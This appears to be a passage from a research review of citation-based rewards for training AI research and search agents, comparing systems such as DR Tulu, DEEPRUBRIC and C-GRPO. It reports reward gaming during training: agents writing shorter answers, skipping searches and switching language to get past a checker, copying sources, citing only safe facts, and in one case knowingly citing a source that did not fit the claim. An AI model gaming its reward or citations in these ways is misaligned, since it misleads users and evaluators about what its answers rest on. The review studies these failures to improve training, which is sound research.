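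A reward can discourage a model from trading correctness against citation quality by requiring both. In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an answer, label its own citation errors and then correct them. The corrected answer receives +1 if its citation F1 is at least 0.8 and its correctness is at least 0.45, and −1 otherwise. Another reward requires the correction to be no worse than the first attempt on either measure. On ASQA, reinforcement learning with these rewards raised citation F1 from 80.6% to 85.2% and correctness from 40.8% to 43.4%. The classifier AlignScore provided the citation rewards and a different classifier computed the final scores, which makes the result stronger evidence than if one classifier had done both.

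By contrast, *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the classifier's support score, which was also used as a training reward. Its models diagnose heart conditions from patient records or answer legal questions, without inline citations. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the support score for its diagnoses rose from 47.6 to 78.2. Their F1 against the recorded diagnoses, which is measured without the classifier, rose from 37.0 to 54.5. Ordinary fine-tuning on example diagnoses also raised F1, to 49.1, but lowered the support score to 36.5.

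### Agents that search and longer reports

Except in *Think&Cite*, the experiments on cited answers gave the model its passages in advance. They can show that a model learned to use and cite those passages, but not whether the same reward would make an agent search more thoroughly or settle for pages that are easy to cite. Most answers were also shorter than 100 tokens, so the model hardly had to organize an argument or keep track of many sources.

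In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) compared four checkers for training an agent that ran its own searches in a medical library. The reward multiplied a score for correctness and format by $1 + \phi$, where $\phi$ was the average verdict over the answer's claims: +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one, each weighted by the checker's confidence. One checker labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ stayed near zero and the agent learned almost nothing about supporting its claims.

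With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters. Because $\phi$ is an average, one safe claim scores as well as ten supported ones. A penalty for very short answers made the answers longer, but then the agent stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. After a bonus for searching and new limits on the number of searches, the agent began to answer in Chinese, which the English-only checking prompt could not handle.

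A small medical entailment classifier caused none of these problems, and the agent trained with it gave answers slightly closer to physicians' answers (a similarity score of 0.600, compared with 0.591). Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one. That is only a hypothesis, because the difference is small and each checker was used in only one training run, but the shortcuts were too large to be noise. *StepGap* (2026) had more success with a checker that combines an entailment classifier and a language model. Rewarding each search step raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.8% to 35.4%, but the answers were short and factual.

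For longer texts, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) rewards models for the share of their sentences that are supported and evaluates them with held-out checkers. It also supplies the passages. For full research reports, Chen and colleagues still test for entailment. They check some claims only against the sources cited in the same paragraph and use a judge model to check the others against the wider body of evidence. Shao and colleagues and *DEEPRUBRIC* use a judge model to rate support and relevance.

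## Training report-writing agents with a judge model's citation score

Shao and colleagues provide the most detailed record of training with a judge model's citation score. They released DR Tulu, an open research agent, in November 2025 and published the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their appendix gives the training steps at which they switched the citation reward on and off, and they compared two training runs that differed only in that reward.

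### A supervised start and 9,000 questions

DR Tulu starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It has three tools: a web search that returns short extracts, a browser that returns the text of a page, and a paper search that returns paragraphs from scientific articles. It first learned to use them by imitating about 16,000 worked examples, most of them written by GPT-5.

For reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues collected about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. Roughly 5,000 were real user questions on general and scientific topics, and 4,000 came from an existing dataset that already included rubrics. The full training run took 4,000 steps, 70 days and about 27,000 GPU-hours.

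GPT-4.1-mini scored each report against a rubric for its question. The policy also received separate auxiliary rewards for citations, correct formatting, and searching. The search reward reached its maximum at three searches.

Skipping the supervised stage led to a higher training reward but much lower benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues suspect that the policy may partly have learned to write what GPT-4.1-mini, the training judge, scores highly, since the benchmarks use other judges. A higher training reward is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another when the two started training from different points. But within a single run, benchmark scores usually rose along with the reward.

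### Negative rubrics

A fixed rubric can't cover every behavior a policy will develop, so DR Tulu's rubrics change during training. For most questions, a program first searches the web and a language model turns the results into a permanent set of criteria. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the eight rollouts for a question, including their search results, and proposes up to five new criteria. It writes positive criteria for valuable qualities that the existing rubric misses and negative criteria for bad habits it finds in the rollouts.

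If criterion $r_k$ has weight $w_k$, and the judge's rating $J(r_k, y)$ of report $y$ is 0, 0.5 or 1, the rubric score is

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, J(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}.$$

Only positive weights count in the denominator. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weight 1 each and a negative criterion for a bad habit with weight −1. A report that meets both positive criteria scores 1 if it avoids the bad habit and 0.5 if it doesn't.

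The citation reward can't discourage copying retrieved text, but Shao and colleagues expect negative criteria to suppress it, among other habits. GPT-4.1 can detect the copying because its input includes both the search results and the report.

However, they did not publish measurements of copying. Their evidence for negative rubrics comes from a small experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single request for a survey article. Some rollouts answered with Python code, a known quirk of Qwen models. After GPT-4.1 added criteria against irrelevant code, code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric. Code in a survey article is much easier to spot than a report that follows its sources too closely.

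Negative rubrics also depend on differences between rollouts. GPT-4.1 is instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to all the responses. After scoring, the program deletes any added criterion on which all eight rollouts score the same, and keeps at most the five with the widest spread in scores. If only three of the eight rollouts copy their sources, a negative criterion can make copying less likely and stop the habit from spreading. If all eight copy, the method can't remove the habit, because the program deletes the criterion. Keeping it wouldn't help, since GRPO gets no training signal from a penalty that is the same for every rollout.

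### Most of the ScholarQA gain came from citations

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks. Only ScholarQA, which has 100 questions about scientific literature, scores citations separately. Its overall score is the average of rubric coverage, answer precision (a measure of relevance), citation precision and citation recall. The table shows how these four measures changed during the main run. The scores for steps 1,000 and 1,900 are from *DEEPRUBRIC*.

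| Checkpoint | Citation reward | Rubric coverage | Answer precision | Citation precision | Citation recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | Not yet used | 81.4 | 91.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 72.3 |
| Step 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 84.8 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 86.7 |
| Step 1,900 | Off since step 650 | 89.6 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 86.8 |
| Step 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 92.4 | 98.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 | 88.3 |

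Reinforcement learning raised the overall score by 16 points, of which the two citation measures account for 11.3. Their contribution was larger at step 1,000, about 12.5 points, but citation recall then slowly declined, and the later gains came from content.

GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reward, but the benchmark uses a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the citation gains are not just an effect of GPT-4.1-mini's preferences. Gemini is not a very reliable judge of support either, since it agreed with researchers on only 69% of claims in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. The final model averages 35.8 citations per ScholarQA answer, but it is unclear whether it also learned to cite more often, because there is no count for the earlier checkpoints.

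A published sample answer about a genetic variant shows that errors remained. It recommends laboratory tests and states that variant catalogues "emphasize the need for functional characterization". The source list shows only a title for this citation. The title includes the number of variants reported for a disease but doesn't mention a need for functional characterization.

### Switching the citation reward off

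Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650 because it had stopped rising and was slowing training. To test whether this did any harm, they trained from the step-650 checkpoint with and without the reward and compared the results at step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
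| ScholarQA | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench (general reports) | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

They conclude that the rubrics, rather than the citation reward, drive DR Tulu's gains. The result does support switching the reward off at that point, since 650 more steps with it brought no visible benefit on these benchmarks. The run without it scored slightly higher, but the difference is probably noise. Most of it comes from HealthBench, and the final model's scores with the same browser differ by more than a point between two of their tables on both HealthBench and ScholarQA.

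The comparison can't show what the reward did during the first 650 steps, because both runs used it then. By step 1,000, citation precision and recall were each about 25 points higher than after supervised training. Measuring how much of this gain came from the citation reward would require a run that never used it.

It also shows little about citation quality after step 650. Shao and colleagues did not publish separate citation scores for the two runs, and citation precision and recall together make up only an eighth of the average. If both were five points lower without the reward, the average would fall by 0.6 points. The ScholarQA score would fall by 2.5 points, unless better content made up for the loss. Better content did so in the main run between steps 1,000 and 1,900, when the reward was off. Citation precision fell by 2.0 points and recall by 2.4, but rubric coverage rose by 4.8,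 and the overall score hardly changed.

The rest of the main run suggests that the reward matters over a longer period. Shao and colleagues switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. By the end, precision had returned to its step-1,000 level, but recall was 4.5 points below its own level at that step. This evidence is uncontrolled, since no parallel run continued from step 3,350 without the reward, and the scores come from separate evaluations. Still, it is consistent with the policy learning to cite early on and slowly losing that behavior when little in the reward maintains it.

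Another of their experiments gives weak evidence about the early steps. They trained three models for 500 steps, each with a different kind of fixed rubric, one of which was a single generic rubric for every question. These runs ended before the citation reward was normally switched off, so all three models should have had it throughout. ScholarQA scores rose by 7 to 10 points, even with the generic rubric, while scores on the other three benchmarks changed by between −3.6 and +0.4. The shared citation reward would explain this pattern well, but all three models also trained only on questions about scientific literature, which may have helped them on ScholarQA in other ways.

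### Qwen3-8B as the judge

To test whether reinforcement learning had improved DR Tulu only by passing on the abilities of stronger models, Shao and colleagues repeated the first 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's own starting model, as both judge and rubric writer. They again used the citation reward for the first 650 steps.

| Model | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
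|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 steps with GPT-4.1 models | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 steps with Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |

(The paper prints the first average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

Using the weaker judge, Qwen3-8B, lowered the average score by 1.3 points. The trained model still gained 13.0 points on ScholarQA, compared with 13.5 under the stronger judge, but it made only about a third of the combined gain on the other benchmarks. A small model may be good enough at checking a claim against a short passage but worse at judging whether a report covers its subject. This is an inference from overall scores, because the separate citation scores for this run are unpublished.

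The Qwen3-8B run also lacked the protection against copying that negative rubrics are supposed to provide, a weakness these benchmarks might not reveal. Because of the model's limited context length, Shao and colleagues showed it only the final answers, not the search results, when it wrote new criteria, so it could not have recognized text copied from those results.

### Rubrics from evidence trees

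In June 2026, *DEEPRUBRIC* introduced an agent with the same base model as DR Tulu and a similar citation reward, but its rubrics stay fixed during training. *DEEPRUBRIC* starts with the evidence and writes the question last, whereas DR Tulu's training starts with a question and then needs criteria for a good answer.

A language model picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, divides it into narrower questions, and retrieves documents for each. It repeats this up to three levels down, which gives a tree of about 55 questions. It then selects about five of the narrowest ones, combines them into a single research question, and turns their evidence into about seven criteria.

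For example, a tree about reservoirs might lead to the narrow question of how much capacity Lake Orrin has lost, with the water board's survey as evidence. The final question might ask how sediment affects the region's water supply, and one criterion would require the report to give the loss as 18%. Other criteria cover reasoning, such as whether the report compares the lakes. GPT-5.1 checks each question and its criteria, and is instructed to treat negative criteria as a problem unless they are clearly justified. This process produced 9,064 questions, of which 200 were used for supervised training and the rest for reinforcement learning.

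The rubric accounts for half of the reward and citations for a fifth, so going from no citation credit to full credit adds as much to the reward as meeting 40% of the rubric. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, scores both parts.

The rubric and the citation score catch different errors. An agent can satisfy a factual criterion from memory without citing a source, and it can accurately cite a source for a fact the rubric does not mention. To test the rubrics, the team altered three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version about 94% of the time, compared with 87% for rubrics based on a web search for the question.

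After 140 training steps and about 750 GPU-hours, the agent's ScholarQA score rose from 79.5 to 86.0, its citation precision from 83.9% to 91.5%, and its citation recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. As with DR Tulu, the two citation measures account for about 70% of the gain in the overall score. The gain was smaller than DR Tulu's, mainly because this agent already cited well after imitating only 200 examples by GPT-5.1. DR Tulu's citation precision was 65.3% after imitating 16,000 examples, so the quality of the examples may matter more than their number.

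*DEEPRUBRIC* reports higher citation precision for DeepRubric-8B than for DR Tulu, but it uses DR Tulu's checkpoint from step 1,900, when DR Tulu had trained for 1,250 steps without a citation reward. The final version of DR Tulu has almost the same citation scores as DeepRubric-8B, but took far more resources to train. Human evaluators also compared 30 pairs of reports blind. On citation quality, DeepRubric-8B won 11, lost 7 and tied 12. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur almost half the time. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested both agents with the same search tools and found nearly equal averages over four benchmarks, 55.2 for DeepRubric-8B and 55.5 for DR Tulu.

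These results don't isolate the effect of the citation reward. The ablations in *DEEPRUBRIC* change how the rubrics are made and keep the mix of rewards constant. They show that a citation reward does not guarantee a large gain. With rubrics based on a web search, the ScholarQA score rose by only 1.1 points in 75 steps, compared with 5.6 for the evidence-tree rubrics.

### Other agents with a citation reward

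Some developers leave citations out of the reward. *O-Researcher* (2026) describes an agent whose reward covers report quality, tool use and format, with quality divided into comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, make the value of citations depend on the rest of the report. If $s$ is the rubric score and $f$ the share of cited facts that their pages support, the reward is

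$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,f s.$$

Multiplying the rubric score by the citation score means that a report that fails its rubric completely earns nothing, however good its citations. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses a sum instead, so such a report could still earn 0.2 for its citations. Multiplication therefore prevents the agent from making up for poor content with easy, well-supported statements.

But $f$ covers only facts with citations, so an agent that cites only its safest fact gets full marks, as with any reward for precision alone. The problem is limited because a report with no citations gets $f = 0$ and some rubrics include criteria about sources. The formula also ignores any citation that the judge, GPT-5-mini, labels "unknown", so the agent isn't penalized for citing an unclear page. The largest model, with 35 billion parameters, completed 30.7% of the tasks in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark that checks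 answers against their cited sources, while DR Tulu completed 1.6%. The ablation in *QUEST* compares stages of training, so how much the citation term contributed is unknown here too.

Xie and colleagues also found that judging reports one at a time could make the scores useless. When the judge rated each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1, the total was close to 1 in about half of cases. They then had the judge score the agent's report and a reference report side by side. DR Tulu uses the same three-level scale for its rubrics, but it reduces the problem by deleting added criteria that don't distinguish between rollouts.

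*AgentCPM-Report* (2026) describes a reward for individual paragraphs that compares the agent's citations with a list of correct ones. A single invented citation reduces the citation score to zero, and a paragraph may contain at most 12 citations. Using a list avoids the errors of a support judge, but it can mark a good source as wrong if that source is missing from the list.

Zhu and colleagues trained their own agent on the questions from *DEEPRUBRIC*. Their judge also scores citation quality in the final report, but their main addition is a reward for the research itself. Each page the agent opens earns credit for new evidence that helps meet a criterion, and a search earns credit if it led to a page with such evidence. This raised the average over four benchmarks from 58.2 to 61.7, though none of the published scores measures citations separately. Repeated evidence earns nothing, so the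 agent has no reason to collect redundant sources, but it also gets no credit for confirming a fact with a second, independent source.

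## Training search agents to cite evidence for each step of an answer

Developers of search agents usually reward only the correct answer when a hard factual question has a single name as its answer, because such a question has an answer key and a research report does not. An agent that guessed correctly then gets the same score as one that verified every clue. Zhang and colleagues designed citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) to also credit evidence for the intermediate steps. They released CaRR in January 2026 and published it at the ACL conference in July.

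### One question, step by step

One training question is which body took over a scenic road beside an international river in the early 1970s. To identify the road, the agent starts with a charity that raises money for three health organizations and follows clues through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway. The answer is the St. Lawrence Parks Commission in Ontario.

An agent rewarded only for correct answers found the commission in 21 rounds. It identified the highway and the road but not the city, which it thought might be Ottawa or St. Paul. An agent trained with CaRR found the commission in 41 rounds and also identified the charity, the hospital, the depot and the city, Kingston. Both agents answered correctly, so a reward based only on the answer gives each of them 1.

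Before training, CaRR has a language model split each question into single facts, with placeholders for the entities the agent has to find. This question could be split into eleven facts:

| | Fact | All entities named in the 21-round answer? | In the 41-round answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A charity raises money for three health organizations, including a hospital. | No | Yes |
| 2 | The hospital's name suggests "God's guesthouse". | No | Yes |
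| 3 | The hospital moved to the site of a former religious college in a city. | No | Yes |
| 4 | The city is famed for its stone buildings. | No | Yes |
| 5 | The city was once a country's capital. | No | Yes |
| 6 | The city's public transit serves a royal military school. | No | Yes |
| 7 | The public transit connects to an intercity bus depot. | No | Yes |
| 8 | The depot is on a boulevard named for a historical figure. | No | Yes |
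| 9 | The depot gives access to a major highway. | No | Yes |
| 10 | A scenic section of the highway became a separate road. | Yes | Yes |
| 11 | Oversight of the road passed to the commission in the early 1970s. | Yes | Yes |

After each rollout, a judge model extracts the names from the final answer. A fact remains eligible only if the answer names all its entities, though the names don't have to match the ones used to build the question. The program then gathers everything the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and the judge decides whether this text fully supports each remaining fact.

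Finally, the program starts at the answer and moves from fact to fact through shared entities. Facts 11 and 10 both involve the road, facts 10 and 9 both involve the highway, and so on. The rubric reward $r$ is the fraction of all the facts that are supported and can be reached this way. If the cited pages support every fact whose entities are named, the longer answer scores 1 and the shorter one scores 2/11, or 0.18.

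The connection requirement stops an agent from collecting facts about unrelated things. The name of the Hôtel-Dieu in Paris also fits fact 2, but nothing links the hospital to the road in Ontario. The requirement also magnifies some of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects fact 7, facts 1 to 6 lose their only link to the answer, and the score falls from 1 to 4/11. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 164 of the judge's verdicts on facts and found 95.1% correct. If the errors are independent, the judge will get all eleven facts right only about 58% of the time.

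### Credit only for right answers

The training method, C-GRPO, combines the rubric reward with $o$, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R = 0.7\,o + 0.3\,o\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest rubric reward among the eight rollouts for the question. If both answers above came from the same group, the longer one would earn 1 and the shorter one about 0.75. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are.

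This condition matters most early in training, when many rollouts fail. Suppose four of the eight exceed the length limit and score 0, while the other four give wrong answers with equally good evidence. If citations earned credit even when the answer was wrong, the four wrong answers would score 0.3. The group's mean and standard deviation would both be 0.15, so each wrong answer would get an $A_i$ of +1 and become more likely. Under C-GRPO, all eight score 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

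A wrong answer can have accurate citations. Another question asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a spy had helped with research for a novel. The agent trained without CaRR gave up and answered "American", citing a Wikipedia page which states that David Ignatius is an American journalist and novelist. A sentence-level check would pass this citation because the page supports the sentence, but the journalist was Godfrey Blunden, an Australian.

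The condition doesn't discourage guessing, since an agent that admits it found no answer also scores 0. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead reward an agent for declining to answer, by an amount that depends on how often the model could already answer the question. Their agent's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 66.2% on the questions it attempted, but fell from 55.2% to 52.9% over all questions. The size of the reward has to be set carefully, because a model without supervised training on searches declined 99.9% of the questions when the reward for declining was fixed at only 0.05.

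### Results on four benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 832 successful searches by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions that a program had generated from a database of linked facts. They compared C-GRPO with plain GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, and with E-GRPO, which gives wrong answers partial credit for the share of the correct hidden entities the agent found.

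The table shows percent accuracy with a context of 128,000 tokens, twice the length used in training. BrowseComp consists of questions about hard-to-find facts, and BrowseComp-ZH is its Chinese counterpart. The other two benchmarks test search and general assistant tasks.

| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
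| 4B, GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| 4B, C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B, before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B, GRPO | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| 30B, C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

With a longer context than the one used in training, C-GRPO beat plain GRPO by an average of 8.0 points for the small model and 6.0 for the large one. With the training context, the gaps were 5.1 and 2.6 points. The gaps probably grew because the GRPO agents had learned to stop early. Their searches became shorter during training, while the C-GRPO agents' searches became longer after an initial drop, so only the C-GRPO agents had much use for the extra context.

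The effect on evidence was smaller. Zhang and colleagues took BrowseComp questions that all the 30B agents had solved and applied the CaRR procedure to the answers. Each question involved 10.1 facts on average. The agent supported and connected 4.5 of them before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after GRPO and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Rewarding only correct answers therefore made the evidence slightly worse, and even the C-GRPO agent supported and connected only about half of the facts behind its correct answers.

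### Reruns by other teams

Two other teams used C-GRPO as a baseline, and they found a much smaller advantage over plain GRPO, or none. *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 30B model on 2,600 questions of its own. C-GRPO scored 23.6% overall, compared with 24.1% for plain GRPO. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained both model sizes and tested them on five benchmarks. C-GRPO's average advantage was 1.3 points for the 4B model and 1.8 points for the 30B model, and on BrowseComp it was at most 0.3 points.

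These teams had little reason to tune a competing method, and they used different questions, judges and amounts of training. Still, both compared C-GRPO and GRPO from the same starting model, so a 6 to 8 point improvement in accuracy is probably not typical. Neither team reported whether C-GRPO improved the citations, so that result remains untested in their reruns.

Xu and colleagues' methods give credit to individual steps of a search. They found that 83.5% of steps in rollouts with a correct answer produced none of the needed evidence, while 7.0% of steps in failed rollouts produced some. They trace each supporting citation back to the step that first found the page and adjust that step's advantage $A_i$ by up to 10%. In a failed rollout, this might change $A_i$ from −1 to −0.9, so a useful search is penalized slightly less but never rewarded. Adding this to C-GRPO raised its overall score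 from 23.6% to 26.0%.

Luo and colleagues go further with a method that can reward a useful step even when the final answer is wrong. It counts evidence the agent retrieves, whether or not the answer cites it, and it beat plain GRPO by 5.0 and 3.6 points on average. Rewarding evidence in a failed rollout is therefore not always harmful. It may do harm mainly when the wrong final answer also receives the credit, as it would if C-GRPO dropped its condition.

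### Which parts of the reward matter

Zhang and colleagues retrained the 4B model with parts of the reward changed. The averages are over the same four benchmarks.

| Version | BrowseComp (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full C-GRPO, rubric weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 36.6 |
| Answer need not name the hidden entities | 16.5 | 34.3 |
| Facts need not connect to the answer | 15.1 | 31.9 |
| Wrong answers also earn rubric credit | 13.3 | 27.1 |
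| Rubric weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 30.8 |
| Rubric weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 32.4 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 30.3 |

Giving rubric credit for wrong answers hurt performance the most, and the model scored lower on all four benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. Without the connection requirement, agents learned to find entities that fitted single facts but were unrelated to the answer. The weight of 0.3 may look better here than it would elsewhere, because the weights were compared on the same benchmarks as the main results.

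No ablation requires the agent to name and connect the entities without also requiring cited pages to support the facts. Part of the gain over GRPO may therefore come from making the agent solve every step, and it is unclear how much the citations contribute.

The agents also wrote better open-ended reports, although their training questions all had short answers. On DeepResearch Bench, the 30B model scored 37.5 before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after GRPO and 42.0 after C-GRPO. The benchmark's judge rated comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, so these scores don't show whether the reports cited their sources more accurately. CaRR is hard to apply to such reports because it takes its facts from the question, and a request for a report rarely states everything a good report should contain.

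### Citations in the wrong place

The judge checks the facts against the pooled pages without seeing the answer, so the reward doesn't depend on which sentence each citation is attached to. If the agent swapped the citations for its sentences about the hospital and the bus depot, the reward would stay the same, but the claim-by-claim score in *DEEPRUBRIC* would fall.

An answer can earn credit for a fact without stating it. The 41-round answer names Kingston Transit and the Kingston Bus Terminal without saying that one serves the other, but fact 7 still counts if any cited page states that connection. There is also no penalty for an unsupported statement about something the question doesn't mention.

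A correctly placed citation can also fail to support its claim. Zhang and colleagues present the C-GRPO agent's answer about the spy as fully solved. According to the question, the spy's husband accidentally revealed his identity to a group of foreign officers. The agent noted in its reasoning that its source described a former acquaintance instead, but decided to cite it anyway.

### Rewarding the exact location of the evidence

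*MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested citation rewards on an agent that answers questions about images of document pages. The agent retrieves a page, crops it in several steps, and then gives an answer and a box around the evidence. The training data contains the correct box, so the citation reward needs no support checker.

The reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 0.40 for a correct answer, 0.35 for the final box, 0.10 for the last crop and 0.15 for finding the right page quickly. The score for the final box is the area it shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Zhao and colleagues call the average of this score citation precision, though it measures position rather than the share of useful citations. The crop's score is the fraction of the correct box that it contains, so a crop of the whole page gets the full score.

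They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500 questions about Wikipedia pages.

| Reward | Answer accuracy (%) | Box overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 60.0 | 36.05 |
| Without the crop reward | 57.6 | 34.50 |
| Without the final-box reward | 54.0 | 13.15 |
| Without both citation rewards | 54.2 | 20.56 |
| Without the answer reward | 53.2 | 41.65 |
| Without the search reward | 54.8 | 35.95 |
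| Supervised training only | 45.8 | 18.66 |

Removing both citation rewards cut the overlap from 36.05% to 20.56%. Removing only the final-box reward cut it even more, because the agent then made oversized crops to be sure of covering the evidence. The agent trained with citation rewards also did better on a test that was not part of its reward. A judge model rated the evidence in the box as sufficient and directly supporting the answer in 44.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a baseline without citation rewards.

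The effect on accuracy is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.2% without the citation rewards, but it fell almost as far without the search reward, which has little to do with citations, so the full version may have scored well by chance. But agents with citation rewards were 2.5 to 5.8 points more accurate than the baseline in all six comparisons, across two model sizes and three datasets, so the rewards probably do improve accuracy somewhat. Answering correctly and citing well also compete to some extent, since the overlap was highest when correct answers earned no reward.

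Zhao and colleagues isolate the effect of the citation rewards more cleanly than Zhang and colleagues do, because they remove only those rewards. They also measure where each citation points, which CaRR does not do. But every answer in their tests has its evidence in one box on one page, so the tests don't measure how well an agent connects evidence from several sources.

The two projects also differ in how they treat wrong answers. In MCite-RL, a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.60 for finding the right page and marking the right box. Rewarding wrong answers this way is less risky than it would be in CaRR, because an agent that marks the correct box has found the evidence it needs. CaRR accepts any entities that fit the facts, so an agent could document the wrong ones thoroughly and still be far from the answer.

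## Copying from sources under a support reward

An agent can write a supported sentence by restating what a source says or by copying its words. A support checker passes both, and copying is easier and safer. A reward for support can therefore teach an agent to copy even when the user asked for a synthesis.

### Why copied sentences pass

A copied sentence follows from the passage it came from, so even a perfect checker will usually pass it. Real checkers also tend to favor sentences that share words with the source. *FEQA* (2020), a paper on evaluating summaries, warned that entailment models may rely on simple cues such as word overlap. A classifier that does this might accept "The ministry overruled the water board" when the source says the water board overruled the ministry, because both sentences contain the same words.

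*Verify with Caution* (2025) found the same bias in later checkers. It grouped claims by how many of their two-word sequences also appear in the source, and the checkers' verdicts depended heavily on this overlap. Such checkers may penalize a system for avoiding verbatim copying or for drawing valid conclusions.

Small errors are also hard to detect from overlap, as *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) points out for scores that count matching words. If a report copies the survey's sentence "Between 1990 and 2020 Lake Orrin lost 18% of its storage capacity to sediment" but changes 18% to 8%, 13 of the 14 words still match.

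A sentence copied exactly can still mislead when its context changes. Suppose the survey describes Lake Venn and continues, "It has lost 11% of its capacity." If the agent copies that sentence after one about Lake Orrin, "it" refers to the wrong lake. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) examines errors of this kind in summaries made of copied sentences. The researchers suspected that entailment classifiers would miss them, because the classifiers check small pieces of a summary separately.

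### "Almost identical" in the judge's instructions

A judge model's instructions can strengthen the incentive to copy. *DEEPRUBRIC* counts a statement as fully supported only if most of its information is supported by or extracted from the snippet and parts of the two texts are "almost identical". *LongCite* used nearly the same definition to evaluate citations earlier, in 2024, and *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* did so in April 2026.

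A judge that takes the second part literally will rate an accurate paraphrase as partially supported. Under the formula in *DEEPRUBRIC*, the paraphrase scores 0.67 and a copy scores 1. If this happened to every claim in a report, copying would raise the citation score by 0.2 and the total reward by 0.04. The gain is small, but GRPO magnifies small differences when the rollouts are otherwise equal. The project also set its KL penalty to zero, so nothing held the policy close to its original style.

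We don't know whether the agent learned to copy, because the team published no measurements of copying. The judge may have followed the first part of the definition and accepted paraphrases. Other instructions avoid the problem. For example, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) counts a statement as fully supported if it can be reasonably inferred from several points on the page.

### Precise but less useful answers in 2023

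The link between copying and citation scores appeared in commercial products before anyone studied it in training. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people rate the answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat gave to 1,450 queries. The raters first scored how helpful each answer seemed and then checked its citations.

| System | Citation precision (%) | Similarity to the source (BLEU) | Perceived usefulness (1–5) |
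|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5 | 44.1 | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7 | 22.3 | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0 | 30.0 | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6 | 28.6 | 4.62 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Across the four systems, citation precision had a correlation of 0.80 with BLEU similarity to the cited sources and −0.96 with usefulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both correlations, since copied text is nearly always supported but may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was mostly irrelevant.

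Four systems are too few to establish a general rule. The correlation with similarity becomes negative when Bing Chat is excluded. The differences in usefulness are also small, and all four products have since changed or disappeared. The example about evolution is better evidence, because it shows how an answer can earn a high citation score without helping the reader.

### How much copying adds to the reward

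*Copying Is Not Grounding*, from October 2026, directly measured the incentive to copy. The experiment gave a model a question and several passages, and rewarded it for the share of sentences in its answer that a checker found supported. A sentence counted as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words that also occurred in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

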